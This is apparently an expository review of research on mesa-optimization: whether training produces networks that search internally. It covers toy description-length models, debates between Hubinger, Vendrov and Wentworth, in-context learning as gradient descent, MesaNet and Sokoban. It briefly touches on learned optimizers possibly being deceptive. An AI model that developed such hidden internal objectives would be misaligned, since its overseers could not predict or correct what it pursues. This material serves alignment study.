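Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², an arbitrary choice that means each extra bit of search takes more bits to produce than the last. The slope of the bracket is then 1 − 2x/N, which is zero when x = N/2. With 10 situations, x* is 5. Producing this much search takes 25 bits, and the other 975 provide 97.5 bits of tuning per situation, for a total of 102.5. With 50 situations, x* is 25. Producing this much search takes 625 bits, and the other 375 provide 7.5 bits of tuning per situation, for a total of 32.5.

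With 10 situations, the learned model's own search supplies about 5% of the optimization and adds very little to the total, which would have been 100 without any search. With 50 situations, search supplies about 77% and raises the total by more than half from the 20 it would have been without any search. Beyond about 63 situations, the whole budget goes into search.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. If the 50 situations fall into 10 groups, and a single policy works for each group, then N is really 10 and x* is 5 again. If one policy works everywhere, N is 1 and x* is half a bit. In Manhattan, for example, there are about 21 million pairs of origin and destination, but "take the street that leads most directly towards the destination" probably works for a large share of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N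 is somewhat vague, because we can divide an environment into situations at many levels of detail.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also assume that f(x) doesn't depend on N, reasoning that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is applied. When they posted the argument on a forum, one reader thought this was plainly false because efficient search relies on knowledge of the particular problem. Finding the longest path through a network, for example, is hard in general but easy if the links all run one way and never form a loop. The reply was that f(x) only has to be relatively independent of the environment, but the reader had the opposite intuition.

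The result depends heavily on this disagreement. If the number of bits needed to encode search grows in proportion to the number of situations, N, so that f(x) is (N/10)x², nothing changes with 10 situations. With 50, x* is still 5, and the total falls to 22.5 bits. More diversity still leaves less tuning for each situation, but it no longer leads the model to search more.

The same reader expected that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another reader offered a game as a counterexample. The player starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and then a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the result with 256 random-looking bits. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences win, but nobody knows how to recognise them without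 running the function. A program that tests sequences will almost always win, while a simple fixed rule will win about half the time. The first reader accepted that such tasks exist but did not consider this one realistic, and admitted having no definition of "realistic".

### The price of running a search

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, accepts that search is often the shortest solution but denies that this tells us much about neural networks. By search he means evaluating candidates and returning the best, which is roughly what Demski calls selection. His argument leaves open whether training produces controllers with goals.

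Vendrov first argues that description length ignores how much computation a program needs. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Likewise, a maze program that tries every sequence of turns could be extremely short, but a maze with 2,000 junctions has about 10⁶⁰² sequences. Vendrov thinks search seems natural to programmers because their time usually costs more than the computer's, so they value programs that are short and easy to write.

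A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov imagines one with 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. A search that gets one junction further at each step would cover only 50 of the 2,000 junctions in our maze. Cleverer parallel methods take fewer steps, but they generally need more arithmetic or a more complicated program. Any computation used for search is also unavailable for running a better policy directly. Vendrov suspects training may produce a diffuse collection of heuristics instead.

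His second point is that training can favour solutions with longer descriptions. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This favours solutions with a small L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, twenty-five weights of size 1 have a norm of 5, while a single weight of size 6 has a norm of 6. Weight decay therefore favours the 25 weights, even if the single weight is much easier to describe.

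Vendrov allows for some exceptions. If a model has to solve random mazes with few regularities to exploit, heuristics may not save any computation, and even a mild preference for simplicity could then lead to search. Evolution may also differ from gradient descent, because a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued that DNA determines the brain's structure only indirectly, which puts pressure on evolution to compress it, while gradient descent sets every weight directly.

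### Goals in, plans out

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) replied that the critics pictured search too narrowly, as "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones. He agreed that this is usually inefficient, but he expected training to produce general-purpose search, a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it.

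One of his examples is planning a trip to buy groceries. A busy person finds a gap in their calendar, picks a shop near wherever they will be, and then remembers that the frozen food has to go straight home, which favours the end of the day. Each step rules out a huge number of plans, so the person doesn't have to list thousands of complete trips and compare them individually.

Vendrov argues that search takes a lot of computation, so Wentworth needs to explain how efficient search could also be general. Efficient search uses heuristics, and a heuristic that works for one problem may be useless for another. But some methods for producing heuristics are general. The best understood is to relax a problem by ignoring some of its constraints, solve the easier version, and use that solution as a guide to the original.

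If we ignore a maze's walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. Suppose a partial route has covered 30 metres and ends 40 metres from the exit in a straight line. Any path that begins this way must be at least 70 metres long, so a program that already knows a 65-metre path can abandon this one. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses such sums to decide which partial routes to extend first.

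Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, someone with very little free time should look for a gap in the calendar first, whether they are planning a workout or a trip to the cinema. A system could therefore learn its heuristics once and use them for many goals.

He also argues that retargetability is useful even in a system that only ever has one final goal, because it makes recursion possible. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A program that accepts any start and end point can call itself to solve this smaller path-finding problem, but a program written only for trips to Seattle can't.

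Wentworth also defends the original claim about compression. If a solution depends on fewer weights, more weights are free to vary, so the solution takes up more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find it. Suppose a network has 100 weights with 16 possible settings each. A solution that fixes 30 of them leaves 16⁷⁰ possible networks, while one that fixes 40 leaves 16⁶⁰. Choosing the weights at random would be about a trillion times more likely to produce the first solution than the second. How closely gradient descent resembles a random choice is an empirical question.

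Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". In an exchange under his essay, Vendrov discussed Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations directly. He thought it would be strange to call this search, since it never evaluates a possible answer, but Wentworth's description seemed to include it. Oliver Sourbut, a reader of Wentworth's essay, had the same worry about the exact formula for least squares. He would reserve the term for algorithms that weigh proposals.

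Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search specifies what goes in and what comes out, but not how the search works, so it limits what his argument can establish. A network could turn many goals into good plans without comparing candidates. It would then meet his definition, but it would not clearly be a mesa-optimizer under the internal-search definition. It would still be retargetable, which may matter more to anyone worried about what the network will pursue.

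### What Vendrov conceded

Vendrov replied to Wentworth that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained models. After reading the essay, he thought such algorithms were substantially more likely, even though they need a lot of computation. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The transformer, the design behind most language models, has separate weights for each layer.

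That restriction weakens the maze argument considerably. A program can specify a step once and repeat it as often as needed, but a network without recurrence needs a new copy of the step in each layer. If one step of a search takes 500 bits to specify and the search needs 40 steps, the copies take 20,000 bits, ten times as much as the stored path. Hubinger and colleagues also expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely in systems that can save intermediate results and return to them. A transformer recovers some of this ability when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back as input.

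Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, thought Wentworth had left out a more direct pressure. Agents in the real world often face situations they could not have memorised, and failure may be fatal. Selection then favours generality directly, whether or not it also favours short descriptions. Ruthenis compared this to training that never repeats an example, and Wentworth agreed the point was important. The argument seems to answer Vendrov's doubts about compression, but it only gives a reason to expect competence on unseen inputs, which a good controller might also have.

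Vendrov maintained his objection to the compression argument. If most of a network's weights were free to vary, he would expect it to be possible to shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 to 100. But his impression in 2022 was that networks could be shrunk only by a factor of about two before their performance dropped dramatically.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that a twofold reduction would already be a lot, and that free directions don't always correspond to weights that we can delete. Suppose a network's output depends on two weights only through their product. We can double one and halve the other without changing the output, so there is one free direction and only one effective parameter. But deleting either weight would make the product zero, so we have to keep both.

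Bushnaq also suspected that preferring a small norm might be nearly equivalent to preferring a short description. Some of his calculations suggested that the loss rises less steeply around a solution when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. Weight decay might encourage this by penalising the passing of information around the network. He had not formalised that step, and he wasn't sure that the resulting measure was exactly Kolmogorov complexity. Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if the two preferences turned out to be roughly equivalent.

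A theorem now supports Bushnaq's suspicion for one kind of network. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers looped networks, which reuse their weights, and allows each weight only a fixed number of values. For large functions, the smallest norm needed to compute a function grows in proportion to the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity. For example, a complexity of about a million bits corresponds to a norm of roughly 50,000, up to a constant factor. The logarithm appears because the position of a non-zero weight also carries information, and picking out one position among a million takes about 20 bits.

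The restriction to a fixed set of values prevents a network from replacing one large weight with many tiny ones, a trade that makes norm and description length diverge. The theorem also concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach. And since looped networks can run for a long time, the result doesn't answer Vendrov's point about fixed computation. Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea*, sketches a theory that does include limits on running time and memory, although it too concerns recurrent networks and an idealised form of learning.

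### A penalty on time

If training penalised running time as well as length, it would favour search less. Hubinger and colleagues expect a time penalty to make the base optimizer work out heuristics in advance and store them in the weights (amortised computation). The size of this effect depends on how heavily running time is penalised. The table compares three ways of getting through the 2,000-junction maze, again with illustrative figures. Lengths are in bits, and the last two columns add a penalty for running time.

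| Method | Steps | Length alone | Plus 1 bit per doubling of steps | Plus 1 bit per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored path | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,011 | 2,020 |
| Efficient path-finder | 100,000 | 1,600 | 1,617 | 2,600 |
| Trying every sequence of turns | about 10⁶⁰² | 800 | 2,800 | about 10⁶⁰⁰ |

When only program length matters, the crudest search is favoured. A mild penalty on running time favours the efficient path-finder, and a heavier one favours the stored path. Vendrov notes that gradient descent holds the amount of computation fixed instead of penalising running time. A method that exceeds the limit is therefore impossible, while one within the limit incurs no penalty, except that it takes up room that other computations could have used.

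A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logical operations, such as AND and OR. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that neither the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer. The idea is that any circuitry for searching would be wasteful if the designer could build in the right answers.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a reason to doubt this for some sets of tasks. Suppose a circuit has to solve a huge number of learning problems, such as classifying an image after seeing a set of labelled examples. A table of solutions grows with each new problem, but a learning algorithm stays the same size. If each table entry needs 1,000 operations and the learning algorithm needs a million, the algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 problems.

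A reader objected that there are other alternatives to learning, such as a circuit that identifies which kind of problem it has and applies a good rule for that kind. The reader argued that people use machine learning only because they don't know how to write such rules directly. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. He would be surprised if anything were much faster than a method like gradient descent for a large enough set of functions. The reader agreed that a table would fail if there were infinitely many functions, but still expected very good heuristics to beat learning. In any case, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) points out that a preference for speed never acts alone in neural networks, because their training already favours simplicity.

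### What training would have to do

Compression could produce a mesa-optimizer only if the training situations were so varied that storing rules for them would take many weights, and no small set of shared rules could cover most of them. Training would also have to favour solutions with roughly the shortest descriptions, measured by what the network needs to implement them. A search that takes one line in a programming language may take thousands of weights in a network that can't repeat a step. This bias would have to be strong enough to affect which solution is learned even when a longer one was slightly more accurate.

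The search would also have to run within the computation available to the network and give better answers than heuristics that used the same amount. If the best short procedure were a controller, such as the rule of keeping one hand on the wall, compression would favour that instead.

Finally, gradient descent would have to get there through small steps that each reduce the loss, at least roughly. Hubinger and colleagues call a solution reachable if such a path leads to it, and they worry that much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves performance. For example, a network that generates possible moves gains nothing from them until it can also evaluate them.

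We can add this to the toy model by supposing that any search takes 100 bits before it produces any benefit. With 10 situations, a model that searches with x = 5 gets 92.5 bits per situation, which is worse than the 100 it would get without searching. With 50 situations and x = 25, it gets 30.5 bits, which is still much better than the 20 it would get without searching. But the first 100 bits still bring no improvement, so the slope of the loss does not favour using them for search. The parts needed for search would first have to be useful for something else. Predicting the consequences of a move, for instance, could be useful to a network long before it can compare one move with another.

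## Networks that learn from examples in their input

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, search has an advantage when a system faces many situations that each need a different policy. Such situations are hard to count in mazes and city streets. Experimenters can ensure there are many by giving a network a new problem with every input, along with some solved examples. If the network gets better at the problem as it reads more examples, while its weights stay fixed, it is learning in context. Stored answers are useless when problems never repeat, so the weights must hold some procedure that turns examples into answers. Some of these networks are small enough for researchers to write the procedure down and compare it with the trained weights.

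### What changes when a new task arrives

Meta-learning, or training on many tasks so that new ones are quick to learn, covers methods that differ in what training produces.

It can produce an update rule. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the usual gradient step with the output of a second network:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), φ)

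Here f is the loss on the current problem, θ stands for the weights being trained to solve it, and g is the second network, which has its own weights φ. The second network is recurrent, meaning that it keeps some of its activations from one step to the next. It applies the same rule to each weight in θ separately, so it can be small even when it trains a network with tens of thousands of weights.

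The learned rule lowered the loss faster than the standard hand-designed methods did when training a network to read handwritten digits. It was still faster when the network had 40 units instead of 20, or two hidden layers instead of one. It failed when the experimenters changed the function that each unit applies to its input, because this change fell outside the family of problems the rule had learned about.

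Training can also produce starting weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the method for learning each new task, and looked for weights from which one or a few steps work well. With one step of size α, they minimize

Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i. Consider a model with a single weight and two tasks, whose losses are θ² and 2(θ − 9)². Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 6, where the losses add up to 54. If α is 0.25, one step from there solves the second task but leaves a loss of 9 on the first. Starting from θ = 0 looks much worse, since the losses add up to 162, but one step on the second task goes straight to 9 and the first task is already solved. The method therefore picks 0.

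A third approach keeps the weights fixed after training. In two 2016 papers, Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many reinforcement-learning tasks. As such a network works through a new task, its activations retain information from earlier in the task. Finn and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which uses gradient descent for every new task.

### Optimizing as the task and as a means

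Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, where optimizing is the task the designers set. The learned update rule is a clear case of the latter, because Andrychowicz and colleagues trained it to optimize. Mesa-optimization happens when the designers set some other task, such as winning a game, and training finds a model that optimizes internally because doing so helps with that task.

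The starting weights that Finn and colleagues look for are neither kind of learned optimizer, because people wrote the gradient step that follows. Their term "meta-optimization" refers to the outer training loop, not to a learned optimizer. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that the recurrent networks of Duan and Wang came closest to mesa-optimizers. Wang and colleagues had argued that a network must be running its own learning procedure if it can cope with extremely varied environments without retraining.

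Networks seem to learn from examples in their input, if learning only means that their activations change usefully in response to evidence. It doesn't follow that they compare candidates using an objective, because some very good learning procedures don't.

The distinction between the two sorts of optimization is also less clear here. If every training input is a small learning problem, fitting the examples is more or less what the designers asked for, even if they never said how to do it. A network trained this way that fits the examples in its input by gradient descent is less surprising than one that does so after training on something such as ordinary prose.

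### What a coin predictor has to remember

Suppose each training sequence records flips of a new coin whose chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network has to predict the next flip.

There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin flips. If the probability of heads is p, each sequence with seven heads has probability p⁷(1 − p)³, whatever the order, so the order doesn't help in estimating p. All 120 sequences with seven heads therefore lead to the same prediction, and the 1,024 sequences can be summarized by the number of heads, which has 11 possible values. Statisticians call this number a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity.

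The best prediction is an average of p, weighted by how well each value explains the flips:

∫ p · p⁷(1 − p)³ dp ÷ ∫ p⁷(1 − p)³ dp = 8/12 = 2/3

After h heads in n flips, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 flips, each of the 11 possible head counts gives a different prediction, so an optimal predictor has to distinguish all of them.

If the network had been trained on only one coin, with p = 0.7, it could always predict 0.7 and remember nothing. Training on different coins raises the number of states it needs after 10 flips from 1 to 11, which is still far fewer than the 1,024 possible sequences. The difference grows with length, and after 1,000 flips the count takes about 10 bits while the full sequence takes 1,000. Predicting many coins therefore requires a larger internal representation than predicting one, but that representation is still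 compact.

A network with plenty of memory could still store the whole sequence and count the heads at the end. Transformers can do roughly this, because attention gives them access to every earlier item. A recurrent network with a small memory can't store the whole sequence, so it must summarize as it goes.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that training on many tasks pushes recurrent networks towards Bayes-optimal prediction, because average loss is lowest for a predictor that weighs every possible task by the evidence for it. They argued that the network's memory then comes to track sufficient statistics. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on prediction and gambling problems with known optimal solutions. They compared the networks' outputs with the optimal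 ones, then looked for a way to translate between the internal states of the trained network and the optimal system, so that either could take over from a translated state of the other and continue in the same way. The trained and optimal systems behaved alike and could approximately simulate each other.

The optimal coin predictor updates a count after each flip and computes a fraction from it, without trying candidate values of p, the probability of heads. A network can therefore learn a new coin's bias as fast as possible without being a mesa-optimizer, so fast learning is poor evidence of internal search.

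### A gradient step inside one layer

Linear regression is a more promising place to look for an internal optimizer, since one standard way to solve it is gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave small transformers ten examples, each with an input x of ten numbers and an output y. The outputs followed a linear rule, y = Wx, with a new W for each input sequence. The transformer had to predict y for an eleventh x.

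The loss for a guess W on N examples, and the change that one gradient step makes to the guess, are

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If the guess starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head can compute this formula exactly. A head gives each position a key, a value and a query. It scores how well the current query matches each key, multiplies each value by its key's score, and adds up the results. Standard transformers first pass the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and sum to one. Linear attention skips this step. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs, and the query is the new input, one layer of linear attention computes the formula above, with η/N absorbed into its weights.

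Suppose the rule is W = (2, 3), and the examples are (1, 0) with output 2 and (1, 1) with output 5. With η/N = 0.5, one gradient step from zero gives the weights (3.5, 2.5). For the new input (0, 1), these weights predict 2.5, but the right answer is 3. The attention head computes the same 2.5 without explicitly forming the weights. The new input has a match score of 0 with the first example and 1 with the second, so the head outputs half of 5. With η/N = 0.6, the prediction for this input would be right, but no step size can recover the rule itself, because one step from zero always gives a multiple of (7, 5).

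Training won't necessarily find the weights that let a layer do this. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer and compared it with one gradient step, using the best step size they could find. The two had the same loss and nearly identical predictions. They then rescaled the trained weights and averaged them with their hand-constructed weights, and the resulting network also had the same loss. This is better evidence than matching outputs, because averaging the weights of two networks that work differently usually produces a network that performs badly.

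The trained layer's loss also rises in the same way as the gradient step's on inputs larger than those used in training, which were between −1 and 1. Doubling every input doubles the right answers, but the gradient step's answer grows eightfold because it is the product of three doubled quantities and a fixed step size.

### Several layers, and sequences instead of examples

A second layer can take another step, computed from the remaining error. In the example above, the total squared error on the two examples falls from 29 to 3.25 after one step and 0.625 after two.

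Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking the directions in which the examples vary most so that one step size suits all directions better. Tuning ten numbers was enough to make the variant's predictions match those of a five-layer network almost perfectly. But averaging the weights now raised the loss, so the evidence that the network and the variant work in the same way is weaker than for one layer.

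These networks were trained on ready-made learning problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, each sequence has its own random matrix, and each item is the previous one multiplied by that matrix, plus noise. To get the lowest loss, a network has to estimate the matrix from the items so far, treating each item and its successor as an example.

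Standard transformers seem to do this in stages. Their first layer copies the previous item into the current position, which puts each pair together. Later layers behave almost as if they had no softmax. When the experimenters replaced one of these layers with a linear layer trained to imitate it, the loss hardly changed, provided the items had enough dimensions. A seven-layer transformer improved over a sequence almost exactly as seven steps of a refined gradient method did. The match is more impressive because the experimenters had tuned that method for its own performance, not to fit the transformer.

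They also trained probes on the activations. The next item became easier to read at deeper layers, which might be true of any good predictor, whatever its method. They trained a second probe to read a more specific quantity, the current item rescaled to allow for how the earlier items vary, which the improved gradient method needs as an intermediate step. That also became easier to read with depth, though a probe result doesn't show that the network uses the quantity.

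The most direct result on compactness comes from networks built only from linear attention. Training left their weights so regular that von Oswald and colleagues could describe each head in each layer using 16 numbers instead of 3,200, with almost no loss of accuracy. The network was compact in the sense that it had few effective parameters. The tasks probably helped a great deal, though. They used random rotations, which treat every direction alike, so the network had nothing to gain from weighting coordinates differently. Real data are rarely so symmetrical. Although the formula was short, it was hard to read as gradient descent, so the experimenters turned to probes.

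Their last experiment gave the sequence-trained transformers ordinary regression problems, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, with no further training. The error rose at first, then fell as the examples accumulated. The networks were pairing every item with its successor, so besides correctly predicting y₁ from x₁, they also predicted x₂ from y₁, which is meaningless. With n examples there are n − 1 of these false pairs. Putting a specially trained marker after each example helped considerably.

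This resembles the maze with red doors. In training, predicting each item from the one before gave the same predictions as working out the rule behind the data. On the new problems the two methods gave different predictions, and the networks kept predicting each item from the one before.

### A layer that solves the problem exactly

Gradient steps approach the best fit gradually, while the exact least-squares formula gives it at once: W = GH⁻¹, where G = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ and H = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. For the two examples above, G is (7, 5), the rows of H are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the solution is (2, 3), the true rule. Like the count of heads in the coin example, G and H contain all the information the solution needs, and their dimensions stay fixed as examples are added.

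The 2023 paper proposed a "mesa-layer" that computes this solution directly. On the synthetic sequences, a network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer beat every other model, including seven-layer transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues take this result as further support for their account of what transformers do. The support seems rather weak, because an exact least-squares solver should do well on least-squares problems regardless of how transformers solve them.

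Their original layer processed a sequence one item at a time, which made it very slow to train. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, rebuilt it so that it could run in parallel, and trained language models with up to a billion weights. Each head keeps two tables of numbers and updates them with every token (a word or piece of a word):

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ

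Here k and v are the key and value of the new token, β controls how much that token counts, and γ controls how quickly the influence of older tokens fades. The head's output is Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ, where q is the query and Λ is a learned term that discourages extreme solutions. Each head computes this with up to 30 steps of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving linear equations by successive improvement.

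The table gives average scores for models with a billion weights, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Higher scores are better. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that makes one small correction per token instead of solving for the best fit.

| Model | Reasoning that needs long context | Recalling facts from the text | Unscrambling words after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
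| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

The transformer's large lead in recall makes sense, because it can look back at every token, while MesaNet has only its tables. G and H hold enough information to fit a line from keys to values, but not enough to find a particular name on an earlier page. Whether a compact state loses anything important depends on what information is needed later, and ordinary text can require too wide a range of details for any small table to keep.

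The exact solution also takes more computation. Von Oswald and colleagues let each head stop once its answer was accurate enough, which cut the average from 30 steps to about 9 with no loss in performance. In each layer, only one or two heads needed more steps as the text got longer.

MesaNet isn't evidence about whether training produces optimizers, because its designers wrote the solver. An untrained MesaNet with random weights also solves least-squares problems, though not useful ones. Training determines which problems the network solves, because it determines the keys and values that each head fits. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building optimization into a network in this way might reduce the pressure for another optimizer to arise through training.

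### A list of tasks or a general rule

Tasks never repeated in these experiments. Real training data is finite, so a network might do better by remembering the tasks it has seen.

In the coin example, if every coin in training has a chance of heads of either 0.5 or 0.9, the best prediction after seven heads in ten flips is about 0.63. This is slightly below the 2/3 given by the general rule, which suits coins of every kind. The two predictors differ more on a new coin that lands heads 20 times in 100. The general rule predicts 0.21. The predictor limited to the two training coins assigns virtually all its probability to the fair one, so it predicts 0.5, and more flips of the new coin won't improve that prediction.

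In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the corresponding experiment with linear regression, varying the number of different rules in the training data. With few rules, the transformer behaved as if the true rule had to be one from its training data, and it failed on new ones. Above a threshold number of rules, it behaved like ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights, and it could solve problems with new rules.

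The result complicates the claim that training produces Bayes-optimal predictors. Even if the training data contains a million rules, the Bayes-optimal predictor for that data still uses the list of those rules. The transformer above the threshold did not use such a list, and its success on new rules depended on falling short of the optimum for its training data.

Description length offers a natural explanation. A rule with ten weights takes 160 bits to store at 16 bits per weight, so a list of a million rules takes 160 million bits, while a procedure for least squares stays the same size however many rules there are. This is the same argument as for the maze, with tasks in place of junctions. But a list needs fewer examples, since without noise one is normally enough to pick out a rule from it, whereas fitting ten unknown weights from scratch takes ten.

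Work from 2025 supports this trade-off. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues) models transformers as a mixture of a predictor that memorizes tasks and one that generalizes, with the balance set by how well each fits the data and how complex it is. The mixture closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues) finds that with an intermediate number of tasks, a network can learn the general rule first and then drift towards the specific tasks in its data, the reverse of the better-known cases in which a rule replaces memorization. It explains the drift using the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity. Early training favours the general solution because it is simpler, but the more complex solution's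 lower loss counts for more as training continues.

Variety in training pushes networks towards a compact general rule, but how much variety they need depends on their size and how long they are trained. A compact rule that appears halfway through training may be gone by the end.

### Evidence from a real language model

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested in 2022 that language models might learn in context in a similar way, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complicated process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected that the supporting experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples, while language models pick up the ability from ordinary text. They also objected that the weights in the theoretical constructions look nothing like those of real models.

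They then compared two ways of teaching LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, from the same examples: putting the examples in its input and adjusting its weights by gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and the order of the examples mattered more for one method than for the other.

This counts against the simple claim that reading examples is equivalent to training on them. It is weaker evidence against what the regression experiments found, because the gradient steps in those experiments adjust a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Those steps wouldn't be expected to have the same effect as changing all seven billion weights of the language model. To test whether LLaMa also takes such steps, researchers would have to find a small model of this kind in its activations, and it isn't obvious what problem that model would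 be fitting.

### Does fitting count as searching?

It is doubtful that the one-layer network qualifies under the internal-search definition, even though gradient descent on weights is one of the standard examples of search under that definition. When the guess starts at zero, the error on each example is the example's output with the sign changed, so the layer never tests a guess. It adds up the example outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. We can describe this arithmetic as gradient descent, but we can also call it a similarity-weighted sum without mentioning optimization.

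The case for calling the network an optimizer is stronger when it has several layers. Each layer after the first works from the remaining errors, so the network produces something like a series of improving guesses. It still doesn't store the guess W anywhere, or the loss as a single number, but it does have the individual errors, from which we could calculate the loss. The objective therefore isn't explicit if it has to be a separable part of the network, but it probably is if researchers only need to be able to find it and change it, since altering an example's remaining error changes what the later layers fit.

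MesaNet raises the question in another form, because a layer can reach the same answer by an exact formula or by a series of improvements, and it would be odd if that choice decided whether the layer was searching. Exact solvers were already awkward for Flint's definition. In his comment on Wentworth's essay, Sourbut treated the search as the weighing of a proposed method, and the formula as just a very good heuristic. A person with a line to fit recognizes the kind of problem, recalls that least squares has a formula, judges that it will work here, and applies it. The person might have rejected the formula if, for instance, the problem had too many dimensions. On this view, a trained regression network only applies a method that gradient descent on its weights had already selected before the network received the problem.

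Under the outcome definition, the networks produce accurate predictions for a huge variety of rules, as long as the inputs stay within their training range. They do badly on Flint's perturbation test. In the construction from 2022, the layers keep a running total for the new input and add to it at each step. If someone adds 1 to the total halfway through, the later layers still add the same amounts, and the answer is off by 1. The square-root program recovers from this kind of interference because it recalculates its error from the current estimate. So a network can carry out the steps of gradient descent but lack the robustness that made gradient descent Flint's first example.

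The goal-description definition separates the shallow networks from the deep ones. If the one-layer network in the example minimized its error, it would answer 3 for the input (0, 1), but it answers 2.5, so the formula predicts its output better than the goal does. For a deep network that nearly reaches the best fit, "it finds the line that fits these examples" is a short description that stays accurate when the examples change. New examples give this network a new objective without changing its weights, which makes it unusually retargetable, although its only possible objectives are fitting lines.

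The same description works for a single head of MesaNet, but not for the whole model. Each head finds the best fit from its keys to its values, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what text the model will produce. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. A language model could therefore solve thousands of optimization problems for every word it writes, and whether its choice of words optimizes anything would still be a separate question.

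## A network trained to play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. One wrong move can make a level impossible to finish, whereas a wrong prediction in the regression problems has no effect on the next problem. A network that plays Sokoban well must somehow take later moves into account, and researchers have worked out much of how one such network does this.

### Moves with no way back

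The standard levels have four boxes and four target squares in an 8 × 8 area surrounded by walls. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target makes the level unsolvable, even though many moves remain.

An area this size allows up to 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. The median solution for the training levels takes 30 moves, and there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 moves. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists don't expect any method to solve all large levels quickly.

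Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). A plain list with one 30-move solution per level would take 54 million bits at 2 bits per move. Their best-known design has about 1.29 million weights, or 41 million bits at 32 bits each, so the list wouldn't fit. It also wouldn't help the network solve new levels.

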